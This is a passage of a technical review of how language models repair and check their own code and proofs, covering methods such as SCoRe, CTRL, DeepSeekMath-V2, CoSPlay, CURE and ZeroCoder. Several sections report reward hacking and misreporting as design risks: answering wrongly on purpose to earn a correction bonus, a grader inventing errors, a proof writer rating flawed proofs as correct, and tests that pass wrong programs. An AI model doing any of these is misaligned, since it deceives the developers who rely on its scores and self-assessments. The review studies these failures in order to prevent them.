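| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval (Arimbur) | 5 | 90.9% | 93.3% |
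| Llama 4 Scout, HumanEval (Arimbur) | 5 | 86.0% | 89.6% |

Repair's gains over fresh attempts are small. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved four more problems. Arimbur also sampled fresh attempts with more randomness than repairs, which could have affected either score. Repair used 11–54% fewer tokens, but much of that reduction probably comes from stopping at the first success, while the fresh-attempt runs drew five samples for every problem.

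In Verma's results, the benefit of repair depends on what it is compared with. The 1.5B model scored 12.2 points higher with repair than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. The likely cause is that the models stayed close to the failed program in their prompt, which Verma calls anchoring. Depending on the model and the feedback, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Anchoring does less harm in stronger models, whose failed drafts are better starting points.

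Verma also found that real test output helped no more than telling the model only that its program was wrong. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small models, instead attributes the value of feedback to the counterexample from the test run, not to seeing the failed code again. Both results give reason to doubt that a small model benefits from seeing its failed program.

Feedback can also help without diagnosing the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote programs to control robots. The share of failures they recovered from within five retries was 18.1 percentage points higher with feedback than with fresh attempts. Feedback from a different run of the same task did almost as well, and the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from general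 information about the task, which a developer could put in the first prompt.

Coding agents, which search a codebase, edit files and run commands, routinely test their work. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents at work. They then had three agents attempt 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, under different limits on running code. Banning code execution lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In one comparison, Claude Code solved 64% of tasks with unlimited runs; with none, it solved 63% and used 56% fewer tokens.

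One reason is that the agents' checks often revealed no error for further repair rounds to fix. The commercial agents finished 54–66% of tasks with a single edit, and 81–100% of their failed solutions had passed the checks they chose to run.

The experiment doesn't show that running code is useless, because 200 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of a few points and the commercial models may have seen these public bug fixes in training. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with an older open model to address the concern about training data, but that model solved only 10% of tasks with or without running code. The commercial agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The experiment also didn't compare repair with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute, so it doesn't answer Olausson and colleagues' question for agents.

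### Accurate feedback that models don't use

Poor diagnosis explains only some failed repairs. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a solver model up to ten rounds to answer each question in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

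All five solvers, including Claude 3.7, stopped improving before they reached the accuracy they would have had by using all the sound feedback. On competition maths, even the best solver remained 15–25% below that level. o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds and attributed 62.8–100% of them to a failure to act on clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on competition maths when it received explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

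Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, had a program write the feedback, which removed the remaining doubt about its accuracy. Models had to write text that met exact requirements, such as a word count or a list of required and forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every violation, including how many words to add or remove. Nineteen models had eight revisions each, with 480 cases for each of three types of requirement.

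Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Among the other models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%. Better first drafts didn't explain the differences. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B beat each of three other models by 42.5 to 77.1 points when both models revised the same drafts.

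Depending on the type of requirement, 79–90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. Clearing the earlier conversation and keeping only the current draft and its feedback raised the rate at which GLM-4 9B escaped the repetition by 49.2 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it met all the requirements by only 5.0 points. For some other models and tasks, clearing the conversation made repetition more likely.

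Neither experiment involved code, where a failing test shows that the output is wrong but often not which line caused the failure. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the strongest models use feedback that states exactly what to change. A developer using a weaker model should check how often it acts on correct feedback before trying to improve the feedback.

### What to return and when to restart

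A good default is to give the model the error message and the failing input, with the expected and actual outputs. In Arimbur's HumanEval experiments, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, an error that Python's message identifies directly. They fixed only about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, where the message may show little more than that a test failed. The failing input and both outputs matter most in those cases. Some tests should be kept out of the loop for a final check, because a model may write code that handles only the inputs it has seen.

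Asking the model to diagnose the error before it rewrites the code is worthwhile. When Arimbur had models reason through the error first, the gain from two rounds of repair grew by 1.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model's starting score varied by 3 points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The evidence for adding traces, which list what the program does step by step, is weaker. Chen, Lin and colleagues used traces in which the model predicted how the code would run, so they could be wrong. Adding them to the test results lowered Codex's accuracy on TransCoder from 91.6% to 87.9% and raised it on MBPP from 69.4% to 70.8%. A trace recorded from a real run would be accurate but can be very long. A shorter option is to point to the suspect lines. FLARE, which Chen, Wang and Qu describe in their survey, does this by using a small model to predict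 where the fault lies.

Two or three rounds of repair are usually enough. The first two produced 76–95% of the total gain in Arimbur's HumanEval results. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, modelled the effectiveness of repair round t as

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. The time it takes to halve is ln 2/λ, which is about 0.5 rounds for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval. Most of their models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three rounds. They propose clearing the conversation at that point and starting again from the original problem.

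Declining returns alone don't justify a restart, because fresh attempts have declining returns too. In the example with 20 easy and 80 hard problems, three successive fresh attempts solve about 30, 12 and 9 problems, since the easy ones get solved first. To choose a limit, a developer can repair half of the failures that remain after each round, start again on the other half, and compare how many problems each approach solves with the same number of tokens.

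If the model produces a near-copy of an earlier program, or the same wrong output on the same test, that is a good reason to restart sooner. The new prompt can include the failing input and its expected output but leave out the failed program, which should reduce anchoring. For models below about 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts are the better default from the start. For stronger models, Olausson and colleagues' results favour writing several drafts and repairing each failure once over repairing a single draft many times.

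## Training a model to correct itself

A new critique prompt does little for a model that tends to replace its right answers with wrong ones, but training can change that tendency. Most of the methods below use reference answers, tests or expert grades during training so that the finished model can revise its work without them.

### Why imitating corrections fails

The simplest method is to collect examples of successful corrections and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. They built the examples in two ways. For STaR, they kept the sessions in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. For Pair-SFT, they paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They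 also made a second version of each dataset, adding examples in which the first and second answers were both right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

The table shows accuracy before and after one revision. The last two columns are b and c from the earlier formula. The last row is SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed instead.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (c) |
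|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Imitation could teach the model to leave right answers alone, but barely improved the model's ability to fix wrong ones. One reason is that the mistakes in the examples come from the model as it was before training. If the examples show it repairing functions that mishandle duplicates, the trained model may handle most duplicates from the start but crash on a list whose values are all the same, such as [8, 8], a bug it has never practised fixing. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch distribution shift. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model corrected more of a fixed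 set of old answers and fewer of its own new ones.

With code, too, Gemini 1.0 Pro got better at fixing another model's mistakes. After Pair-SFT, it could repair 59.8% of the other model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other reason is that the model learns to make no real change on the second attempt, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged, whereas the model before fine-tuning sometimes rewrote much of it. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the mismatch, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model earns the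 same reward for repeating a correct first answer as for correcting a wrong one.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, is designed to discourage that shortcut. In each training session, the model makes two attempts. Between them, it is told that its solution might contain an error, in the same words whether or not it does.

In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward by answering better on the first attempt, so it has to learn to improve on its usual first answers.

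In the second stage, both attempts earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second attempt also gets a bonus for progress. With r₁ and r₂ as the rewards for the two answers, the second attempt earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, repeating a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

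The bonus leaves room for reward hacking. Over both attempts, a corrected mistake earns 1 + α and two right answers earn 2, so with α above 1 a model could get more reward by answering wrong first and then correcting itself. The MATH results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, but it is still worth tracking first-attempt accuracy when reusing the design.

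Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. The original model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the trained model gained 4.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing a loss that the developer could also avoid by not asking for a revision. A more useful comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, which reached 61.8% with one answer, while SCoRe reached 64.4% with two.

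Revising solutions seems to be a better use of extra computation than sampling more of them. A majority vote over 32 fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 solutions with one revision each raised it by 10.5. The contributions of the first stage and the bonus are less certain. Skipping the first stage cut the gain from revision to 2.2 points and dropping the bonus cut it to 2.6, but each reduction amounts to about ten of the 500 test problems.

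Kumar and colleagues got a stronger result for code. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where it revised its programs without seeing any test results. Accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Before this training, the model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. The reward relied on human-made reference answers in the MATH experiment and human-made unit tests in the MBPP experiment. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether a third attempt would help.

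Later work supports the staged design. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. Its best recipe also focuses first on the second attempt, using many revisions of the same first draft, and then trains both attempts together. However, a model probably has to produce some successful corrections by chance before training can make them more frequent. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and found that they did not learn to correct themselves in that language.

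### Training a separate critic

A developer can instead leave the model that writes the code unchanged and train another to criticise it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The writer uses the critique to revise the program. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to grade the critique itself. The 18,820 training problems came from competitive programming sites and included tests. Once trained, the critic works without running any tests.

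This reward is noisy because the revision can fail after a good critique or succeed by luck after a useless one. Xie and colleagues found training with proximal policy optimization unstable, so they switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comparing several critiques of the same program.

The critic first learned to imitate critiques that a model had written while seeing the test results. This made it better at telling right programs from wrong ones, but the revised programs were no better than with an untrained critic. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the untrained critic and the imitation-trained critic both raised accuracy from 7.88% to 8.36%. After reinforcement learning, the critic raised it to 11.76%, the same as an untrained critic that could see the test results. In this case, training made up for not seeing those results.

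The table shows how errors build up as the loop repeats. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote and revised all the programs, and untrained versions of the same model and of GPT-4o were the critics used for comparison. Each cell gives accuracy, then the percentage points lost because revision broke programs that were initially correct.

| Critic | CodeContests, one round | CodeContests, five rounds | MBPP+, one round | MBPP+, five rounds |
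|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 7.9% | – | 77.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4%, lost 1.8 | 9.2%, lost 2.4 | 77.8%, lost 3.5 | 76.0%, lost 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7%, lost 2.1 | 12.5%, lost 2.4 | 77.5%, lost 4.2 | 74.6%, lost 7.6 |
| CTRL | 11.8%, lost 0.9 | 16.2%, lost 0.9 | 78.8%, lost 1.4 | 78.7%, lost 2.4 |

On MBPP+, where most programs were already correct, five rounds of revision with either untrained critic left fewer programs correct than no revision at all. CTRL's critic broke far fewer correct programs, though that number also grew over the rounds, and five rounds gave no better results than one.

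The trained critic's benefits also varied with the model writing the code and the benchmark. When GPT-4o wrote the code, five rounds with the trained critic raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, GPT-4o reached 34.1% with the trained critic but 35.5% with the untrained version. The trained critic also recommended larger rewrites, and some of the rewritten programs ran slowly. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the code for LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that exceeded the time limit rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

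*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses reference solutions to train a critic for reasoning problems. A model often can't find the flaw in an attempt until it sees the correct solution. Training teaches it to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. Plain imitation worked less well here too, and the paper again attributes this to a mismatch: the critic learned from feedback written with the solution in view and wasn't trained to continue from its own text. The method needs a reference solution for every training problem, but no human comments.

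### Grading proofs and checking the grader

A mathematical proof in ordinary language can't be checked with unit tests, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to grade proofs, then used its grades as the reward in training a model to write proofs.

The process began with 17,503 contest problems and a model that wrote proofs for them. Mathematicians gave each proof in a random sample a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The grader learned to write an analysis and a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

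A grader could still earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with errors that didn't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored a set of the grader's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second grader that checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second grader both affected the reward and measured the improvement, so the evaluation is partly circular.

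The proof writer had a related weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest assessment part of its reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

R_proof is the grader's score for the proof. R_assessment is high if the writer's score for its own proof is close to the grader's and its reasons are sound. For a worthless proof, the writer receives 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and gives sound reasons, and nothing if it gives the proof full marks. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The writer therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

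As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and the second grader checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the second grader confirmed no faults, the proof got a score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to an expert or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

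Human input to the reward consisted of the written grading rules and scores for samples of proofs and analyses. The method didn't need reference proofs. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure can still reinforce errors, because if every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof gets full marks and the next grader learns to accept it.

Human experts also graded the contest results, so they are the best evidence that the method works. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of refinement. Shao and colleagues also report that proofs improve steadily over eight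 successive attempts, but they scored that experiment with their own grader.

### Learning from a search over programs

*MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) combines revision with a search over many programs. For each problem, the system builds a tree of programs, which a model extends by writing a new program or revising an existing one. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares all the programs in the tree. The tests came from DeepCoder, an open dataset. Wang and colleagues removed the problems that the model always or never solved, which left 7,992.

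When several copies of one model shared weights, training improved quickly at first and then stalled. The copies came to use similar strategies, their rewards varied less and their answers grew longer. Training two different models side by side, each with its own weights, avoided much of this. After this training, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 8.0 points above the untrained model's, 4.4 above the result with ordinary GRPO and 2.9 above the best result with shared weights. This fits the earlier evidence that a model overlooks the kinds of errors it makes itself, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of learning from a more varied set of programs.

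Two 32-billion-parameter models working together scored 77.7%, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. The score is for the combined system, not for a single attempt by either model.

When the system is in use, the search still needs tests, but it has only the few public ones that come with a problem. Programs that pass these may fail the hidden tests used for grading. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to choose among the passing programs, but the score for a trained pair of 14B models fell from 68.9% to 68.6%. It reached 70.3% when they also gave the models detailed error reports and directed the search towards deeper revision.

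### Training on work that the model ranks itself

All of these methods depend on human-made answers, tests or grades. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed them from the training signal. Their method, MASS, uses one 27-billion-parameter model in every role. The model plans how a team of its copies should divide up a research task, carries out the plan, compares the result with its previous best and revises the plan. It then does each task 18 times with the best plan and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the top 15 runs without the plan in its prompt. The first cycle used 119 runs on eight tasks written by GPT-5.5.

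Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the results on three new tasks. They rated the trained model's work after two cycles above the original model's in 69.9% of judgments. The rate at which the model's own rankings agreed with theirs also rose from 73% to 93%.

Results on public benchmarks are less impressive. The trained model clearly learned to finish more often, but there is little evidence that the finished work got better. On MLR-Bench, where the model has to carry out machine-learning research and write a paper, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. But a missing paper counts as zero, and the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60. The average score of the delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, although this may be because the trained model finished harder tasks that the original had abandoned. A second research benchmark showed the same pattern.

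Scores fell slightly on the two benchmarks where tests decide whether the agent succeeded, from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified and from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. These drops are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may not be real. The scores do rule out any large gain in coding from this training, which contained research tasks rather than bug fixes.

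### Self-checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought and often check a step without being told to. DeepSeek has documented two ways of training models to do this. Guo and colleagues rewarded correct final answers, and the checking emerged during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes such behaviours as arising spontaneously. Shao and colleagues rewarded accurate self-assessment directly.

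Other laboratories plausibly use one or both methods, but a model's behaviour can't confirm this. A model that stops to check its work may have learned to do so from rewards for right answers, from rewards for checking or by imitating another model's output.

The checking may also do less than it appears to. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models wrote after reaching their first candidate answer. Most of the reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The count leaves out any errors the models caught before they reached an answer, so it doesn't show that checking is useless. The result resembles the collapse Kumar and colleagues saw, where rewards for the final answer improved the first attempt and the second attempt corrected little.

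*FABSVer* (2026) notes that models trained on verifiable rewards are often overconfident about their answers. Existing methods typically train a model to solve problems and check its solutions at the same time. They can give it a separate reward for correctly judging whether its own solution matches the reference answer. This reward needs no human input beyond the reference answers the developer already has.

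A developer can measure how much a model's checking helps by comparing the accuracy of the first complete answer in each chain of thought with that of the final answer. If the two are nearly equal, stopping at the first answer would save tokens and lose little accuracy.

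## Letting a model write the tests for its own code

Most programming requests come without tests, so the model has to write them if a loop depends on test results. If the model misreads the request, the program and its tests can both contain the same mistake.

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that finds the second-largest distinct number in a list, and it overlooks the word "distinct". Its program returns 8 for [3, 8, 8], and its test passes because it also expects 8. A correct program would return 3 and fail the test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software that agents produce, treats this as a common-mode failure, in which two pieces of work based on the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. This failure can happen without any training or reward.

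### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are right. Right programs pass the model's tests 80% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 programs, 32 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 73% chance of being right. In general,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)v}$$

where p is the share of programs that are right, and u and v are the rates at which right and wrong programs pass. If shared misreadings let 60% of wrong programs pass, 36 wrong ones join the 32 right ones and the chance falls to 47%.

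More tests help only if their errors are independent. In the first case, passing a second, independent test raises the chance that the program is right from 73% to 91%. In the second case, suppose half of the wrong programs share the tests' misreading and pass every test, while the other half pass each test 20% of the time, so that wrong programs pass a test 60% of the time on average. Passing a second test then lowers the chance that the program is right from 47% to 45%, because right programs sometimes fail a mistaken test, while programs that share the misreading always pass.

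Showing the model its program before it writes the tests makes the tests more likely to repeat the program's errors. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote for buggy programs failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that counted the buggy behavior as correct.

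A developer should therefore have the model write tests from the request alone, in a fresh conversation. This may not be enough, because the same model may misread the request twice. One of the research questions in *Who Verifies the Builder?* is whether the test writer also needs to be a different model.

### Choosing among programs without training

*CodeT* (2022) introduced a way to use unreliable tests without training. As *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes it, a model writes many programs and tests, and the system runs every program on every test. The system groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, ranks the groups by how many tests they pass and how many programs they contain, and takes its answer from the top group. A lone program that passes a few odd tests ranks low because no other program passes the same ones.

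CodeT raised pass@1 significantly on the benchmarks available at the time, but when most of the tests are wrong, it adds little over simply choosing the program that passes the most tests. In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CodeT with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harder benchmarks, where only 14.6% of the model's tests were right. Choosing whichever of 16 programs passed the most tests solved 22.1% of the problems, while CodeT solved 22.9%.

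CoSPlay tries to improve the programs and the tests together. The model first lists possible approaches to the problem and ways in which each could go wrong, then writes half of its test inputs to target those failures. It works out the expected output for each input four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. With 16 programs and 16 tests, the system then runs up to five rounds of four steps:

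1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. Among the tests that at least one program passes, it finds the one with the fewest passes and has the model rewrite it, since those few programs may share its error.
3. Among the tests that at least one program fails, it finds the one with the most passes and has the model fix the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

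If several programs tie at the end, the system runs them on random inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs.

This raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.2%, and 78.3% of the final tests were correct. Most of the gain came from the tests. Accuracy was already 31.9% when Hu and colleagues used the tests to choose among the original model's programs.

The loop can still reinforce a common error, because it favors the majority result. If only two of the 16 programs handle [3, 8, 8] correctly, step 2 may rewrite a correct test for that input. The final tie-break has the same weakness, since it relies on wrong programs giving different outputs.

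Hu and colleagues also work out when passing more tests is evidence that a program is right. The share of right tests has to exceed

$$\rho^* = \frac{\varepsilon_2}{1-\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$$

where ε₁ is the chance that a wrong program passes a right test and ε₂ the chance that it passes a wrong test. Below that share, counting passes favours wrong programs, which can happen to a weak model on hard problems. Strong models have less to gain because most of their programs and tests are already good. CoSPlay raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 65.7% to 68.2%. Simply drawing more samples can also do better on easier problems. On LiveBench, choosing among 256 programs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct beat CoSPlay with the same model.

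### Training on programs and tests that agree

Training can make a model better at both writing code and testing it, so that later answers need less searching. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do both with a method called Sol-Ver. Before training, the model was worse at testing than at programming. It solved 38.6% of MBPP problems, but only 18.6% of its test suites accepted the benchmark's correct solution. Having the model reason before answering and take a majority vote on each expected output raised the share of such test suites to 31.4%. Even then, ranking programs by these tests lowered accuracy from 38.6% to 35.0%.

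Sol-Ver begins with 103,280 problems that the model wrote after seeing snippets of open-source code. The model writes programs and tests for each problem, and if a program passes all the tests, the system accepts both as correct. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate these pairs. A second stage, direct preference optimization, makes accepted text more probable relative to rejected text. The rejected programs are those that failed the accepted tests, and the rejected tests have the same inputs as the accepted ones but different expected outputs.

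Sol-Ver scores both roles only on agreement, so it needs safeguards against easy tests. It selects tests that run as many branches of the program as possible and have varied outputs, because a function that always returned True would pass if every test expected True.

Only 45% of the problems met the requirement of complete agreement in the first round. When the researchers loosened it to accept programs that passed any share of the tests, they got twice as many preference pairs, but accuracy on MBPP fell to 36.0%, below the untrained model's.

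After three rounds of Sol-Ver training, the model correctly predicted 41.5% of expected outputs on LiveCodeBench, up from 20.1%. But the share of wrong programs that passed its tests fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%. The model improved more at predicting outputs than at finding inputs that expose mistakes, which is unsurprising because the training doesn't directly reward catching a wrong program.

### Rewarding tests that catch wrong programs

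*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added that reward. Its method, CURE, trains one Qwen2.5 model to write both programs and tests, using 4,500 competition problems that come with human-made tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program gets a point for every human-made test it passes and counts as right if it passes them all.

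A model-written test that accepts every correct program gains a point for each incorrect program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each incorrect program it accepts. Suppose there are six correct programs and ten incorrect ones. If all six correct programs and three incorrect ones pass a test, it scores 7. A trivial test that every program passes scores 0. A test that expects the wrong output rejects the correct programs, so if four incorrect ones pass it, it scores −4.

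The rule comes from the gap between the rates at which right and wrong programs pass:

$$\mu = \rho(1-\varepsilon_1) - (1-\rho)\varepsilon_2$$

Here ρ is the share of tests that are right, and μ is positive exactly when ρ exceeds CoSPlay's threshold. When μ is positive and the m tests are independent, a right program outscores a wrong one with probability at least about 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). In the opening example, μ is 0.6 without shared misreadings and 0.2 with them, so a 95% guarantee takes 67 tests in the first case and 600 in the second. Even 600 tests would not help against a program that shares their misreading, because the formula assumes independence.

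Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave a score of 1 to any test that accepted all the right programs. The resulting tests were more permissive. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the right tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. At those rates, counting passes works only if more than about 20% of the tests are right with the simple reward, or 13% with CURE's.

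CURE raised the accuracy of single programs by 5.3 points and the accuracy of tests by 37.8 points, averaged over the 7B and 14B models and five benchmarks. It also raised accuracy by 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose the best of 16 programs. A smaller model trained with CURE could then write the tests for training another model, with gains close to those from human-made tests. Human-made tests were still needed earlier, to train the smaller model.

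### Setting two models against each other

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models to write programs and tests. Both start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. The test writer receives the program it has to break and writes exactly five tests. The program writer's reward is the share of tests its program passes. Half of the test writer's reward depends on writing valid tests, and the other half on making the program fail.

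The reward has to cover both difficulty and validity, because training became unstable when the researchers rewarded only difficulty, and the tests became trivial when they rewarded only validity. The researchers also store tests that earlier programs failed in a "Mistake Book" and run new programs on them, to keep the program writer from forgetting what it learned as it adapts to the latest tests. Without the Mistake Book, the 1.5B model's accuracy on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, fell from 72.7% to 69.7%.

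Code-A1 depends on a reference solution for each of its 9,688 problems. The system runs every test on that solution, discards tests that crash or repeat, and corrects wrong expected outputs. A misreading shared by the code and the tests can therefore still affect the choice of test inputs, but not the expected outputs.

One training example shows why it helps the test writer to see the program. The task was to find all unique triplets of numbers with a given sum. A program passed every human-written test but mishandled repeated triplets. After training, the test writer tried the input [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

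### Training without reference answers

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither reference solutions nor human-made tests. One model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and a selection rule, such as CodeT's, picks the programs most likely to be right. Those programs get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This reward is a form of agreement reward, although the agreement comes from running code.

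A test gets 1 point if a program drawn from the selected group passes it. It gets more for rejecting mutants, which are copies of that program to which a tool has added small bugs. A test that can't run loses a point. The weight on mutants rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the model learns to write valid tests before it focuses on writing tests that catch bugs.

Trivial tests earn little reward under this rule because they reject no mutants. When Fan and colleagues removed the mutant reward from their best version, the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the untrained model's 34.7%. But a test that rejects mutants can still be wrong. If the selected program ignores "distinct", it passes an incorrect test that expects 8 for [3, 8, 8]. That test may also reject the program's mutants, so it can earn a high reward.

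ZeroCoder also discards problems on which the programs' test results are too similar. For each problem, it arranges the results in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test, and keeps the problem only if the table has a rank of at least 2, which roughly means that the programs differ in which tests they pass. The filter kept between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the model.

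Without labels, the best selection rule raised the coding average from 34.7% to 39.8%, while three others reached only 35.1–36.3%. A developer without labelled problems would have struggled to know which rule to use. The rules also make fixed assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, and those assumptions can become wrong as the model changes. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift.

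Their remedy uses ten problems with reference solutions and tests. Before each training step, the system tries 80 settings of the selection rule on these problems and keeps the one that picks the most correct programs. This raised the average to 42.2%, close to the 43.2% from training with reference solutions and tests for every problem. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the rule that scored 39.8% without labels scored 37.1% when the ten labelled problems were added to its training data.

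Training both skills mattered. When the researchers trained the model only to write programs, its average fell below the untrained model's, to 31.1% with tests written once in advance and 32.9% with tests written during training.

### One shared model or two

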